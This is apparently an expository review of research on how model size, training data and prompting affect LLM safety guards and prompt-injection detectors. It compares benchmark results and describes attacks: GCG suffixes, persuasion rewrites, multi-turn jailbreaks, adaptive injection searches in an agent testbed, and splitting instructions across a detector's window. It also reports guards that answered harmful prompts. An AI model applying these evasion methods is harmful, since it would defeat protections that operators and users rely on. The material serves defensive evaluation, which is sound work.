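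### Attacks the classifier has not seen

Developers don't know which attacks a guard will face, so it matters how well robustness to one attack carries over to others. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against GCG, then tested them against BEAST, a weaker attack. Robustness carried over at every classifier size, in proportion to how well the classifier resisted GCG. Large classifiers had no advantage beyond that.

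The result was different when classifiers were trained on the weakest attack, RandomToken, and tested against the strongest, GCG. Small classifiers improved somewhat, with GCG's success rate falling from above 95% to below 75%, and large classifiers improved less. The researchers suggest that small classifiers learn something simple from random strings, such as ignoring an odd ending, which large ones had already learned. In Canale's reanalysis, this training didn't bring GCG's success rate down to the 10% target for classifiers of any size. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%, so a larger model is unlikely to make up for training a guard only on crude attacks.

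The researchers then took classifiers trained on strings added at the end of a text and used GCG to attack them with strings inserted 90% of the way through. On the Spam task, large Pythia classifiers kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. This is the clearest benefit of size in the study, because the training had not covered this change in position.

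The advantage disappeared when the string moved to the beginning of the text. No size reliably resisted that attack, although the researchers tested only one training run per size because the attack took a lot of compute. Task difficulty also mattered. Even the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 classifier resisted the attack at the 90% position on Spam, but it did not on Harmless.

These results matter for prompt injection, where a hostile instruction may sit anywhere in a web page or email. A developer can include attacks at many positions in the training data, and this evidence suggests that doing so would help more than choosing a larger model. However, the pattern may not hold for the encoders behind most small detectors, which Howe and colleagues didn't test. Pythia and Qwen2.5 read from left to right, so a string can affect how they represent later words but not earlier ones. An encoder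 reads in both directions, so a string in any position can affect how it represents every other word.

A separate filter for unusual text would not have solved the problem either. Howe and colleagues measured perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a text, on 21 texts before and after a BEAST attack. The attack raised the maximum perplexity within a text in only 2 cases and the average perplexity in 9. Perplexity varied so much among ordinary texts that any cut-off would have blocked many of them or missed many attacks. A filter may still add some protection alongside other defences.

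### What each side has to spend

The results so far give the defender's and the attacker's computation separately. To compare them, Howe and colleagues plotted one against the other. The horizontal axis shows how much computation the defender has used for adversarial training. The vertical axis shows how much computation the attacker must then use on each text to succeed on 2% of them. Both axes are logarithmic, and each classifier size has its own line.

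A straight line on such a plot means that

A = c · D^s,

where D is the defender's computation, A is the attacker's, c is a constant for that size of classifier and s is the slope of the line. At a slope of 1, the attacker has to double spending whenever the defender does. Every Pythia classifier in the Spam experiment had a slope below 1, so the attacker could keep up while increasing spending more slowly.

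Suppose the slope is 0.5. If the defender doubles D, the attacker has to multiply A by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. To make the attacker double A, the defender would have to quadruple D. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

Howe and colleagues nevertheless think that larger classifiers could eventually favour the defender. As size increases, the whole line moves up and to the left, so the attacker needs more computation to overcome the same amount of defensive training. If this continues, breaking a sufficiently large classifier would take more computation than training it to resist. This could happen even if the slope for each size stayed below 1, because the defender would gain by switching to a larger classifier with a higher line.

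Part of that upward movement occurs because A and D are measured in compute. Suppose one classifier is 100 times as large as another, but the same number of training rounds protects both against the same number of attack steps. For a fixed D, the larger classifier completes a hundredth as many rounds and, with a slope s of 0.5, withstands a tenth as many attack steps. Each step takes the attacker 100 times as much compute, so A is ten times higher. In general, a classifier k times as large would raise A by a factor of k^(1−s) without being any harder to fool per attempt.

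An attacker who downloads an open guard and searches for a weakness on their own hardware has to supply the extra computation a larger classifier needs, but the operator supplies it when the guard is hosted. A larger hosted classifier therefore hinders the attacker only by forcing more attempts, an effect the experiments found in Pythia but not in Qwen2.5 before adversarial training.

The plot also compares adversarial training, which the defender does once to protect against everyone, with the effort of attacking a single text, which an attacker with many targets has to repeat for each one. The defender is therefore better off than the slopes first suggest. However, an attack that works on many texts at once, such as a universal jailbreak, avoids this repetition, and the experiments did not include one. They also had no protected model behind the classifier that the attack would have to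 get past as well.

### Five sizes of a Claude classifier

None of these classifiers learned to recognise dangerous requests the way a deployed guard does. Sharma and colleagues, whose Constitutional Classifiers also went through human red-teaming, ran a smaller experiment on the effect of size, using classifiers that had learned this way. They trained input and output classifiers from models of five sizes in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, with the same amount of training data and the same training settings. Anthropic has not published the sizes.

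They then measured the share of jailbreaks that each classifier caught within fixed limits on false alarms, a fair comparison that the Pythia experiments lack. In the paper's main evaluation, for example, the guards could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point on a set of multi-turn conversations with real users.

The test material consisted of jailbreak attempts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's researchers built them by combining known techniques, tricks their own staff discovered, and transformations such as ciphers and translation. They discarded attempts that failed to draw a harmful answer from a model without safety training. They also set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, including some designed to bypass systems with guards.

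Detection rose consistently with size. For input classifiers, the gap in detection between familiar and unfamiliar techniques also narrowed, so the larger ones generalized better beyond their training examples. This agrees with the finding that large Pythia classifiers are more robust to slight changes in an attack.

Output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar techniques than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. A technique that disguises the request may still produce an answer much like those in the training data, so it isn't unfamiliar to an output classifier. Some of these jailbreaks also seem to make the protected model less capable, and its garbled answers may look suspicious.

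The test is still static, even though it includes unfamiliar techniques. Nobody searched for the weaknesses of each size separately, so the experiment can't show how much more effort an attacker who did so would need to beat a larger classifier. A smaller concern is that Anthropic used the same training settings for every size. The best settings often differ between sizes, so these may have suited some sizes better than others.

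Size was one of several factors that improved detection. In separate experiments with classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, more training data raised detection substantially, and a wider variety of transformations in that data generally did too. A developer with a fixed budget could spend it on better data for a small guard or on running a larger one. The published comparison varies one factor at a time and doesn't show which gives more protection for the money.

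Young found the opposite order among some released guards, with the smaller version more accurate. ShieldGemma's 2-billion-parameter version classified 62.4% of a fixed set of prompts correctly, and its 9-billion-parameter version classified 54.7%. However, the comparison did not control for how the developers had trained each size.

### Expensive attacks and cheap ones

An attacker will often start with the attack that needs the least computation. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared attacks by how much computation each attack takes to succeed, a method they call compute-aware evaluation. They tested chat models without any guard, so their results concern a model's own refusals. The comparison is still useful here because it includes attacks that read like ordinary language, which the Pythia experiments left out.

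For the size comparison, they used the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. They allowed up to ten steps per request and repeated everything ten times. The first attack was GCG, with white-box access. In the second, PAIR, another language model rewrites the request using the target's answer and a verdict on whether that answer was harmful. The third, JailBroken, applies a randomly chosen template from a fixed set of eight and uses earlier attempts only to decide whether to stop. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged every answer. The paper gives no refusal rate for harmless requests.

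The table shows the average computation per request, in trillions of operations, at which half the requests had succeeded, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

| Size of chat model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

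Attacking the largest model with GCG took 20 times the resources needed for the smallest, while attacking it with the templates took only 2.8 times. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that scale protects well against resource-intensive attacks but leaves a model nearly as exposed to attacks that need few resources.

The difference in cost owes a good deal to how the paper counts operations. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about 2NL operations. A template step therefore costs

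2 · N · L + 2 · N_J · L_J,

where N and L are the target's parameters and the length of its answer, and N_J and L_J are the judge's parameters and the length of what it reads. The judge is larger than any of the targets and reads more than they write, so it accounts for most of the cost, and its cost doesn't depend on the target's size. A GCG step adds the equivalent of 131 further runs of the target, so its price rises almost in step with N. The largest target is about 15 times the size of the smallest, which by itself could explain most of the 20-fold increase even if the attacker needed no more steps.

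The success rates after ten steps don't depend on this accounting, and they support the same conclusion. GCG's rate fell from 99% to 73%, while the template attack still succeeded on 94% of requests against the largest model. But ten steps is a short run for GCG, and a longer attack might have narrowed the difference. The success rates also include requests that a model answered at the first attempt. Howe and colleagues excluded such cases from their own test of chat models, because an attack hasn't defeated a model that never refused.

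Training affected the success rate of the template attack more than size did. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested successive versions of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage of instruction training and on 90% after the last. Across the three Qwen2.5 sizes, the success rate varied by only five percentage points.

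Safety training also helped unevenly. PAIR succeeded on 75% of requests against a version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with additional safety training, compared with 98% against the standard version. But GCG succeeded more often against the safety-trained version, on 67% of requests compared with 36%. The researchers point out that the additional training used attacks in natural language, which look nothing like GCG's strings. The Pythia classifiers trained on random strings had a similar problem when they faced a stronger attack.

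An attacker can also search for adversarial strings on a small model and use them against a larger one, which requires neither the larger model's weights nor the computing power to run the search on it. When Ehghaghi and colleagues fitted GCG strings to the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, 15% of the requests succeeded. More searching on the small model soon stopped helping, and the success rate never approached 50%.

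## Comparisons of released guards on fixed sets of prompts

Most developers who need a guard choose one that is already released. When researchers test these guards on the same fixed prompts, the larger one often does not score higher, though some of these results come from how the tests count errors.

### Ten guards on 1,445 prompts

Young tested ten LLM guards with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 1,445 English prompts in 21 categories. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public collections, about 800 of them jailbreaks or harmful requests and 500 harmless messages. Young wrote the other 145 for the study and labeled 135 of them as prompts a guard should block. Many of those 135 present a harmful request as office work or academic research. Each guard classified each prompt once, so the test represents an attacker who has one attempt and gets no feedback.

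| Guard | Parameters | Accuracy | Refusal rate | Drop in accuracy on new prompts (points) | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 85.3% | 9% | 57.2 | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard | 7B | 82.8% | 8% | 45.6 | 85% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8B | 81.0% | 12% | 37.9 | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 62.4% | 6% | 38.6 | 49% | 23% |
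| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8B | 60.7% | 10% | 40.6 | 49% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B | 59.9% | 36% | 9.9 | 59% | 50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | 5B | 55.5% | 34% | 6.5 | 50% | 49% |
| ShieldGemma | 9B | 54.7% | 4% | 27.8 | 33% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 48.4% | 3% | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
| LlamaGuard-7B, a community version | 7B | 38.0% | 1% | – | – | – |

The refusal rate here counts every benign prompt that a guard did not clear. The last two columns are estimates from Young's counts, based on the assumption that each guard treated the ten harmless new prompts the same way as the other harmless prompts.

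Size predicts neither accuracy nor the drop. The four guards with 8 billion parameters range from 48.4% to 85.3% in accuracy, and the largest guard in the test ranks eighth. The guards with the two smallest drops have 5 billion and 1 billion parameters. However, the test covers a narrow range of sizes, with no small detectors and no guards above 9 billion parameters.

Qwen3Guard has the highest accuracy and the largest drop, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Part of every drop in the table comes from a change in the mix of prompts. Harmless messages make up 38% of the public set but only 7% of the new one, so a guard that passes nearly everything scores much higher on the public set. Llama Guard 3 8B is such a guard, and its accuracy fell by 26 points even though it caught almost the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. The mix can't explain Qwen3Guard's result,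 because its catch rate on harmful prompts fell from about 91% to 30%.

Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the data can't prove it. The new prompts are also a different kind of text. Across all ten guards, the error rate was 97% on requests framed as corporate work, compared with 9% to 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a public set of mostly blunt requests. Some of the new labels are debatable. Young's examples include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed and a plea for an exception to a shop's returns deadline, and the counts imply that a guard had to block both to be marked correct. Alibaba and Google trained their guards to catch dangerous content, so there is little reason to expect those guards to block the returns request.

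For unfamiliar attacks, Young recommends considering Granite Guardian 3.2 and Llama Guard 3 1B, the two guards with the smallest drops in catch rate. Both refuse more than a third of benign prompts. A small drop is a good sign only in a guard that can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, because a guard that flagged a third of all text at random would show no drop. Among the guards that refuse at most 12% of benign prompts, Granite Guardian 3.3 caught the most new attacks, about 44%.

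The same problem affects Young's finding that smaller guards beat larger ones from the same family. Llama Guard 3 1B caught 58% of harmful prompts and refused 36% of benign ones, while the 8B version caught 22% and refused 3%. These guards operate at such different thresholds that their accuracies are weak evidence of which would be better at an equal refusal rate. The two ShieldGemma guards refuse similar shares of benign prompts, so threshold is less likely to explain the smaller one's lead. However, Young also ran five of the guards under seven wordings of the instructions. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, but ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, a much wider spread than the 7.7 points between the two ShieldGemma sizes.

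### Guards that answer the prompt

Two of the guards sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of judging it, Nemotron in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. Young found these cases with an automated search for long, conversational replies and checked a sample by hand. In one case, Granite Guardian answered a request for sample disinformation with a fake news report claiming that coffee makes people immortal.

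A small detector can't fail this way, because its classification head can only return numbers. An LLM guard generates its verdict as text, using a network fine-tuned from an existing model, often a chat model trained to be helpful. Young hypothesizes that some prompts bring back the earlier helpful behaviour when the safety fine-tuning is too weak to suppress it.

Young calls the guard itself a source of harmful content in these cases. That would be true only if the system showed the guard's output to users, which an ordinary deployment has no reason to do. A likelier problem is that the surrounding software expects "safe" or "unsafe" and receives other text, so it has to block or allow the prompt by default. The default matters a great deal for Granite Guardian 3.2, which correctly blocked 49.9% of harmful prompts and, by Young's count, allowed only 12.5%, apparently leaving more than a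 third without a usable verdict. An operator who blocked everything except a clear "safe" would have stopped 87.5% of the harmful prompts, at a refusal rate of 34%.

Operators can also avoid the problem by not having the guard generate text. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built guards from ordinary chat models by asking each model whether a text was harmful and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word. This yields a score between 0 and 1, as a classification head does, and the operator can adjust the threshold.

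### A score that rewards guessing

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, built a much larger set, with more than 100,000 examples from eight fields, including finance, law and social media. They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents and had language models with little safety training write texts that broke each rule. For each harmful text they generated a harmless one on the same topic, which makes the benign half unusually hard to classify.

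A set this broad is useful for measuring coverage, meaning which kinds of harm a guard recognises at all. On Instagram's rules, the 19 guards in the study had an average F1 score of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. An attacker doesn't need a clever way to disguise a request if the guard was never trained to notice that kind of harm. Llama Guard's coverage has widened over successive versions. Its average F1 on Instagram's rules rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth, although the fourth does slightly worse than the third on hate speech.

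Kang and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't make a better guard. Llama Guard 3 averaged an F1 of 0.485 at 1 billion parameters and 0.423 at 8 billion, and Granite Guardian averaged 0.774 at 3 billion and 0.749 at 5 billion. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, with recall R, the share of harmful texts that the guard flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Half the texts in this set are harmful, so a guard that flagged texts by coin toss would have a precision (P), recall (R) and F1 of 0.5. Both versions of Llama Guard 3 had a lower F1. Precision follows from F1 and recall as P = F1 · R / (2R − F1). For private messages on social media, the 1B version's F1 of 0.467 and recall of 0.441 imply a precision of about 0.50, and its precision is close to 0.50 in the other fields too, so it did no better than chance. The 8B version had a precision of about 0.80 on the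 same messages and 0.98 on cybersecurity, but it flagged too few texts to have a high F1. In finance and law, the 8B version also did no better than chance.

The Granite Guardian result has a similar weakness. On private messages, the 3B version caught more harmful texts than the 5B version, but the reported scores imply that it also flagged about 48% of the harmless texts, compared with about 23% for the 5B version.

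Kang and colleagues left ShieldGemma out of their size comparison because both versions did poorly. ShieldGemma 9B still scored higher than the 2B version in every field they tested, whereas Young found the reverse. Since the order changed with the prompts, neither benchmark can establish which version is better in general.

### Suffixes against five strong guards

The set also includes attacks, which Kang and colleagues made by adding suffixes to harmful examples that five of the strongest guards had all flagged. The suffixes were meant to redefine the forbidden categories, distract the guard with another task or give it new instructions. Kang and colleagues refined them with two automated methods that use a model's feedback. The attack success rate is the share of these examples that a guard classified as safe after the suffix was added.

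The suffixes succeeded 92.8% of the time against the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, 77.6% against MD-Judge 2 and 67.7% against Aegis Defensive. A guard that used GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model in 2024, let through 64.5% of the examples, and the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard let through 19.8%. All five guards had recognised every example without the suffix, so their performance on ordinary prompts did not predict these differences.

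WildGuard's lead may come partly from a lower threshold for flagging text. Judging by the guards' scores on private messages, WildGuard flagged about 39% of harmless texts, compared with about 23% for the 5B Granite Guardian. That difference seems too small to explain WildGuard's whole lead. The suffixes may also have been better suited to attacking some guards than others. Someone who spent a week attacking WildGuard alone might find different suffixes that work much more often. A success rate on prepared attacks doesn't measure how much effort such an attack would take, or whether it would take more against a larger guard.

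### An 86M detector beside two 7B guards

Wang and colleagues placed a small detector, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, and several LLM guards in front of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried nine kinds of attack. The table shows the share of attack prompts that got past three input guards, whether or not the protected model then gave a harmful answer. The Llama Guard in this test is the original 7B version.

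| Attack | How the attacker made the prompts | Prompt Guard (86M) | Llama Guard (7B) | WildGuard (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected online | Fixed set of 1,000 | 0% | 56% | 3% |
| GCG | Tuned to the protected model, 500 steps | 8% | 39% | 2% |
| AutoDAN | Tuned to the protected model, 500 steps | 42% | 48% | 2% |
| TAP | Rewritten after each response | 94% | 46% | 6% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | Templates varied over up to 200 queries | 0% | 68% | 0% |
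| DrAttack | Request split into parts | 94% | 84% | 50% |
| MultiJail | Fixed set of requests in Bengali | 100% | 95% | 80% |
| ActorAttack | Fixed set of multi-turn conversations | 99.5% | 97% | 76% |
| X-Teaming | Conversations adjusted to the responses | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Average | | 60% | 70% | 35% |

Prompt Guard stopped almost all attacks that looked like familiar jailbreaks but few that read like ordinary requests, which fits the narrow purpose Meta gave it. It still did better on average than Llama Guard, which is about 80 times as large as Prompt Guard's backbone. WildGuard is the same size as Llama Guard but let through half as many attacks.

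Wang and colleagues measured refusal rates on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look toxic. Their normalised scores imply rates of at least 2% for Prompt Guard, 5% for Llama Guard and 12% for WildGuard, so part of WildGuard's advantage may come from blocking more prompts of every kind. Prompt Guard's low rate is hard to reconcile with Li and Liu's finding that it flagged 73% of ordinary benign prompts. The difference may come from the benign prompts used or from how each team interpreted the detector's output.

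The differences between guards narrow once the protected model's own refusals are counted. Without a guard, the attacks drew a harmful answer 23.7% of the time on average. The rate was 22.7% with Llama Guard, 16.3% with Prompt Guard and 14.3% with WildGuard. Prompt Guard came close to WildGuard because the protected model refused most of the attacks that Prompt Guard missed.

None of the three guards helped against X-Teaming, in which a 32-billion-parameter attacking model plans a conversation and revises it in response to the replies. The attack succeeded on 91% of requests without a guard and on 91% to 96% with one of the three. On the fixed conversations of ActorAttack, WildGuard lowered the success rate from 23% to 15%. A guard that recognises some multi-turn attacks in a fixed set may still be nearly useless against an attacker who can change the conversation as it goes.

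### Training on the right categories

GuardZoo is a newer benchmark that distinguishes between what a guard can learn and what its developer taught it. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, combined 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets and relabelled them under 15 categories of harm. They kept a label where three commercial language models agreed, and human annotators settled the remaining 12,327 cases. They tested the guards as released, then fine-tuned most of them on a separate portion of the data and tested those again.

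| Guard | Parameters | Accuracy as released | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B | 45.1% | 87.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 70.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 66.5% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 77.0% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 76.1% | 89.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 68.1% | 88.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 9B | 63.7% | 88.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 27B | 52.1% | – |

The released guards differ by up to 32 points. Larger size helps in one family, hurts in another and stops helping after 4 billion parameters in the third. The seven guards fine-tuned on the same examples are within two points of one another, so most of the original differences came from training and from how each developer defined harm. After this fine-tuning, larger guards have an advantage of one or two points at most, on prompts that resemble the training data.

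Performance fell on sources that Mo and colleagues had held out of the training data, and it fell by very different amounts for guards that had scored nearly the same on familiar sources. The fine-tuned Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 score of 91 out of 100 for unsafe texts from familiar sources but 37 for those from held-out sources. On the held-out sources, the smaller Qwen3Guard 4B scored 46 and Llama Guard 3 8B scored 66. F1 scores aren't directly comparable across sources if the share of harmful texts differs, but all the guards were tested on the same held-out texts.

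Mo and colleagues also tested whether guards perform better when trained on a narrower range of harms. They fine-tuned five copies of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, each on one group of harms, and compared them with an 8-billion-parameter version trained on all five groups. The small specialized models scored much higher on the misuse of AI agents, with an F1 of 94.4 against 83.1, and slightly higher on cybersecurity, with 83.7 against 81.4. They matched the larger model on physical harm but scored lower on social harms and non-violent misconduct. Increasing the size of the specialized models to 8 billion parameters improved their results little.

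A deployed system must also decide which specialist should read each text. RouteGuard, which Mo and colleagues built from these specialists, uses another fine-tuned Qwen3Guard as a router, which can also clear a text without consulting any specialist. With a 0.6B router, RouteGuard identified the category of harm less well than the single 8B guard, with a category-averaged F1 of 67.8 against 70.5. With an 8B router, it scored 71.0. Specialisation let the specialists stay small but moved some of the difficulty to the router, because a wrong routing decision can keep a harmful text from the specialist that would have caught it. The main practical gain is that a developer can add a specialist for a new threat and update the router without retraining the other specialists.

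### Prompted and fine-tuned guards

McKenzie and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, found that an ordinary chat model with a good prompt beat a guard fine-tuned for safety, even though fine-tuning on the right categories seems to help a lot. They gave Gemma 2 9B a prompt with a few worked examples and compared it with ShieldGemma, which Google had fine-tuned from the same model. Each guard checked both the inputs and the outputs of Qwen3-14B, with its thresholds set so that the whole system refused 15% of benign queries.

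The attacks were black-box, and none adapted to the guard. One paraphrased each request using persuasion techniques and had 40 tries. Another reworded the request and placed it inside a routine task, with 200 tries, and a third changed the text at random up to 1,000 times. An attack succeeded on a request if a GPT-4o judge gave the highest harm score to the answer from any try. StrongREJECT contains 313 requests on many subjects, while ClearHarm covers only severe, unambiguous harm, such as mass-casualty weapons. The table gives the success rates for the two stronger attacks.

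| Guard | Parameters | Persuasion, StrongREJECT | Persuasion, ClearHarm | Rewording, ClearHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma 2, prompted | 9B | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3, prompted | 8B | 33% | 1% | 9% |
| ShieldGemma | 9B | 24% | 13% | 1% |
| WildGuard | 7B | 41% | 64% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 47% | 77% | 42% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 57% | 84% | 28% |

The largest guard, Llama Guard 4, did worst against persuasion. However, some of the released guards were at a disadvantage because McKenzie and colleagues showed output guards only the answer, leaving the user's query blank for guards built to read both.

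In Anthropic's tests, Sharma and colleagues found that fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku classifiers were better guards than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prompting. They prompted Sonnet with instructions alone, with a request to reason first, or with 32 examples from the classifiers' training data. Each guard protected a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against jailbreaks about chemical weapons. The fine-tuned classifiers cut the success rate of unfamiliar jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, the lowest rate of the four guards. They also added the fewest refusals on real traffic and the least computation, bringing the total to 23.7% more than the protected model used alone.

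Much of the contrast is probably explained by how closely the training data matched the test. Anthropic's constitution for these classifiers covered chemical weapons, the subject of the test, and the prompted Sonnet was given at most 32 of the resulting training examples. Google trained ShieldGemma for general content moderation, not for FAR.AI's two sets of requests. GuardZoo supports this explanation, since ShieldGemma 9B gained 25 points there after training on the benchmark's own categories.

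The breadth of the domain seems less important. Prompted Gemma beat ShieldGemma against persuasion on both ClearHarm and the much broader StrongREJECT. Fine-tuning may still suit a narrow subject like chemical weapons, where a developer can generate examples of most variations, while a general model's broad knowledge may help more across many subjects.

The thresholds also differed greatly. McKenzie and colleagues used a 15% refusal rate, which they describe as impractically high. At that rate, prompted Gemma could block any input that scored above 0.047 and any output above 0.011, on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic allowed only half a percentage point of extra refusals on multi-turn conversations. To meet that limit, a guard must give low scores to nearly all harmless text, and a few examples in a prompt may teach this less well than Anthropic's large pools of harmless training data. Prompted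 Gemma might therefore lose its lead at 0.5%. Fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B on data that matches the test, then comparing it with the prompted version at both refusal rates, would help separate the effects of data and threshold.

Neither result shows an advantage for larger guards, because Gemma and ShieldGemma are the same size and Haiku beat a larger model from its own developer. Prompted Gemma had a perfect record on ClearHarm against all three general-purpose attacks, but McKenzie and colleagues then broke it with a staged attack that they designed for guarded systems and tuned to this one.

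## Attacks tuned to a particular guard

The staged attack by McKenzie and colleagues raised the success rate on the ClearHarm requests from 0% to 71%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found similar failures in 12 defences for language models, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

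Four of the 12 defences were guards against prompt injection: Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Model Armor. The first three are small detectors, each with a backbone of 86 million parameters. Model Armor is a commercial Google service whose design is not public.

### An automated search against four guards

Nasr and colleagues tested the guards in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent reads messages, calendars and files and acts on them for a user. Each of the 80 scenarios they used pairs a user's task with an attacker's task. The attacker plants text in something the agent will read, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

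The main attack was an automated search. One language model wrote candidate injections, and another graded the results from 1 to 10. The first model then wrote new injections based on a selection of earlier attempts and their grades. The search also received the guard's confidence score and verdict, and it could make up to 800 queries in each scenario.

The table gives the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, and the search's success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo.

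| Guard | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Search succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |

A static test can greatly overstate how well a guard works. PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, but the search attack got past it in 71% of scenarios. Prompt Guard 2 barely affected either attack.

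The paper reports how many ordinary tasks the agent completed, not how often each guard refused benign traffic. If the guards caused the whole decline in completed tasks, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard each blocked about 47% of the tasks the agent would otherwise have finished, Model Armor blocked 21%, and Prompt Guard 2 blocked 3%. The refusal rate for individual texts is probably lower, because an agent reads several texts per task and one false alarm can spoil the whole task.

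Protect AI's detector and PIGuard are useful to compare because they share an encoder and, with Gemini, the agent completed the same share of tasks under either guard. Nasr and colleagues also tried two other agents. With all four, the search succeeded 19 to 33 percentage points less often against PIGuard, and the agent completed at least as many ordinary tasks. Since the two guards are the same size, training seems to have considerably affected their robustness under adaptive attack. The comparison isn't exact, since the researchers left some scenarios out of Protect AI's results and the search varies a lot from run to run. With 80 scenarios, a success rate of 71% also has a margin of error of about 10 points.

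The guards did make attacks take more queries. Against Gemini, the median rose from 13 without a guard to between 21 and 46 with one. These medians exclude scenarios where the search never succeeded, so they understate the protection from PIGuard, which the search failed to get past in 29% of scenarios. Even so, a determined attacker would have little trouble running a few dozen automated queries.

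People did better than the search. More than 500 participants entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes and produced hundreds of successful injections across the guards. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission, but nobody told them whether a guard was present. The participants and the search both attempted 29 scenarios, which included other kinds of defence. The search succeeded in 69%, the best individual in 75%, and the participants together in all 29.

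The competition doesn't show how much protection each guard adds. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a guard and 23.8% with Prompt Guard 2. Blocking text can't make an injection work better, so the difference probably comes from who took part and how they played. For example, the prizes rewarded short injections, which encouraged people to keep submitting new versions of one that already worked.

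### Injections that read like ordinary instructions

Nasr and colleagues attribute the guards' failures to the wording of the successful injections. Many contained no obviously harmful content and no clear attempt to override the user. A guard that sees such text out of context can't flag it without also flagging a lot of harmless text.

A calendar entry containing an instruction to send the attendee list to the organiser could be a routine request at one company and an outsider's attempt to collect names at another. Because the words are identical, a guard that reads only the entry must give both the same score, however many parameters it has.

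The attacker can choose wording that is common in harmless text. Suppose this wording appears in 2% of benign requests and the operator will accept refusals of 0.5% of all benign requests. Even if all of those refusals fall on requests with this wording, the guard can block only a quarter of the benign requests that use it. If the guard can't tell the attacks from these benign requests, it also stops only about a quarter of the attacks.

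In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) ran a static test of the first version of Prompt Guard on two sets of language tasks, adding a standard injection to some of the texts. The guard caught every injection in both sets, but it also flagged 89% of the clean texts in one and 84% in the other.

A better threshold might have made the guard effective on the first set, where it scored a contaminated text higher than a clean one 92% of the time. On the second set it did so only 75% of the time, so any threshold would have missed many injections or blocked many clean texts. Jia and colleagues write in their introduction that detectors such as Prompt Guard are also largely ineffective against adaptive attacks, but they did not run an adaptive attack on Prompt Guard.

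### Whether a larger guard with more context would escape

A guard could tell the two calendar entries apart if its input showed who had written them, what the user had asked for and what the agent was about to do. Larger guards are better placed to use this information, since they can usually read longer texts and may understand more of the situation, but the operator still has to supply it. A guard with 27 billion parameters that sees only the calendar entry lacks this information, just as one with 22 million does.

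Small detectors sometimes fail because they read too little text at once. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) tested attacks that exploit this on four small detectors: both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, Protect AI's detector and a 125-million-parameter toxicity classifier from IBM. The attacks spread a malicious instruction through a text longer than the guard's window. No part the guard inspects looks suspicious enough to flag, but the protected model reads the whole text and can reassemble the instruction. According to *GuardNet* (2026), which summarises the work, one arrangement got past the 86M Prompt Guard 2 every time. A longer window should help against this attack, but not against the calendar entry, which fits in any window.

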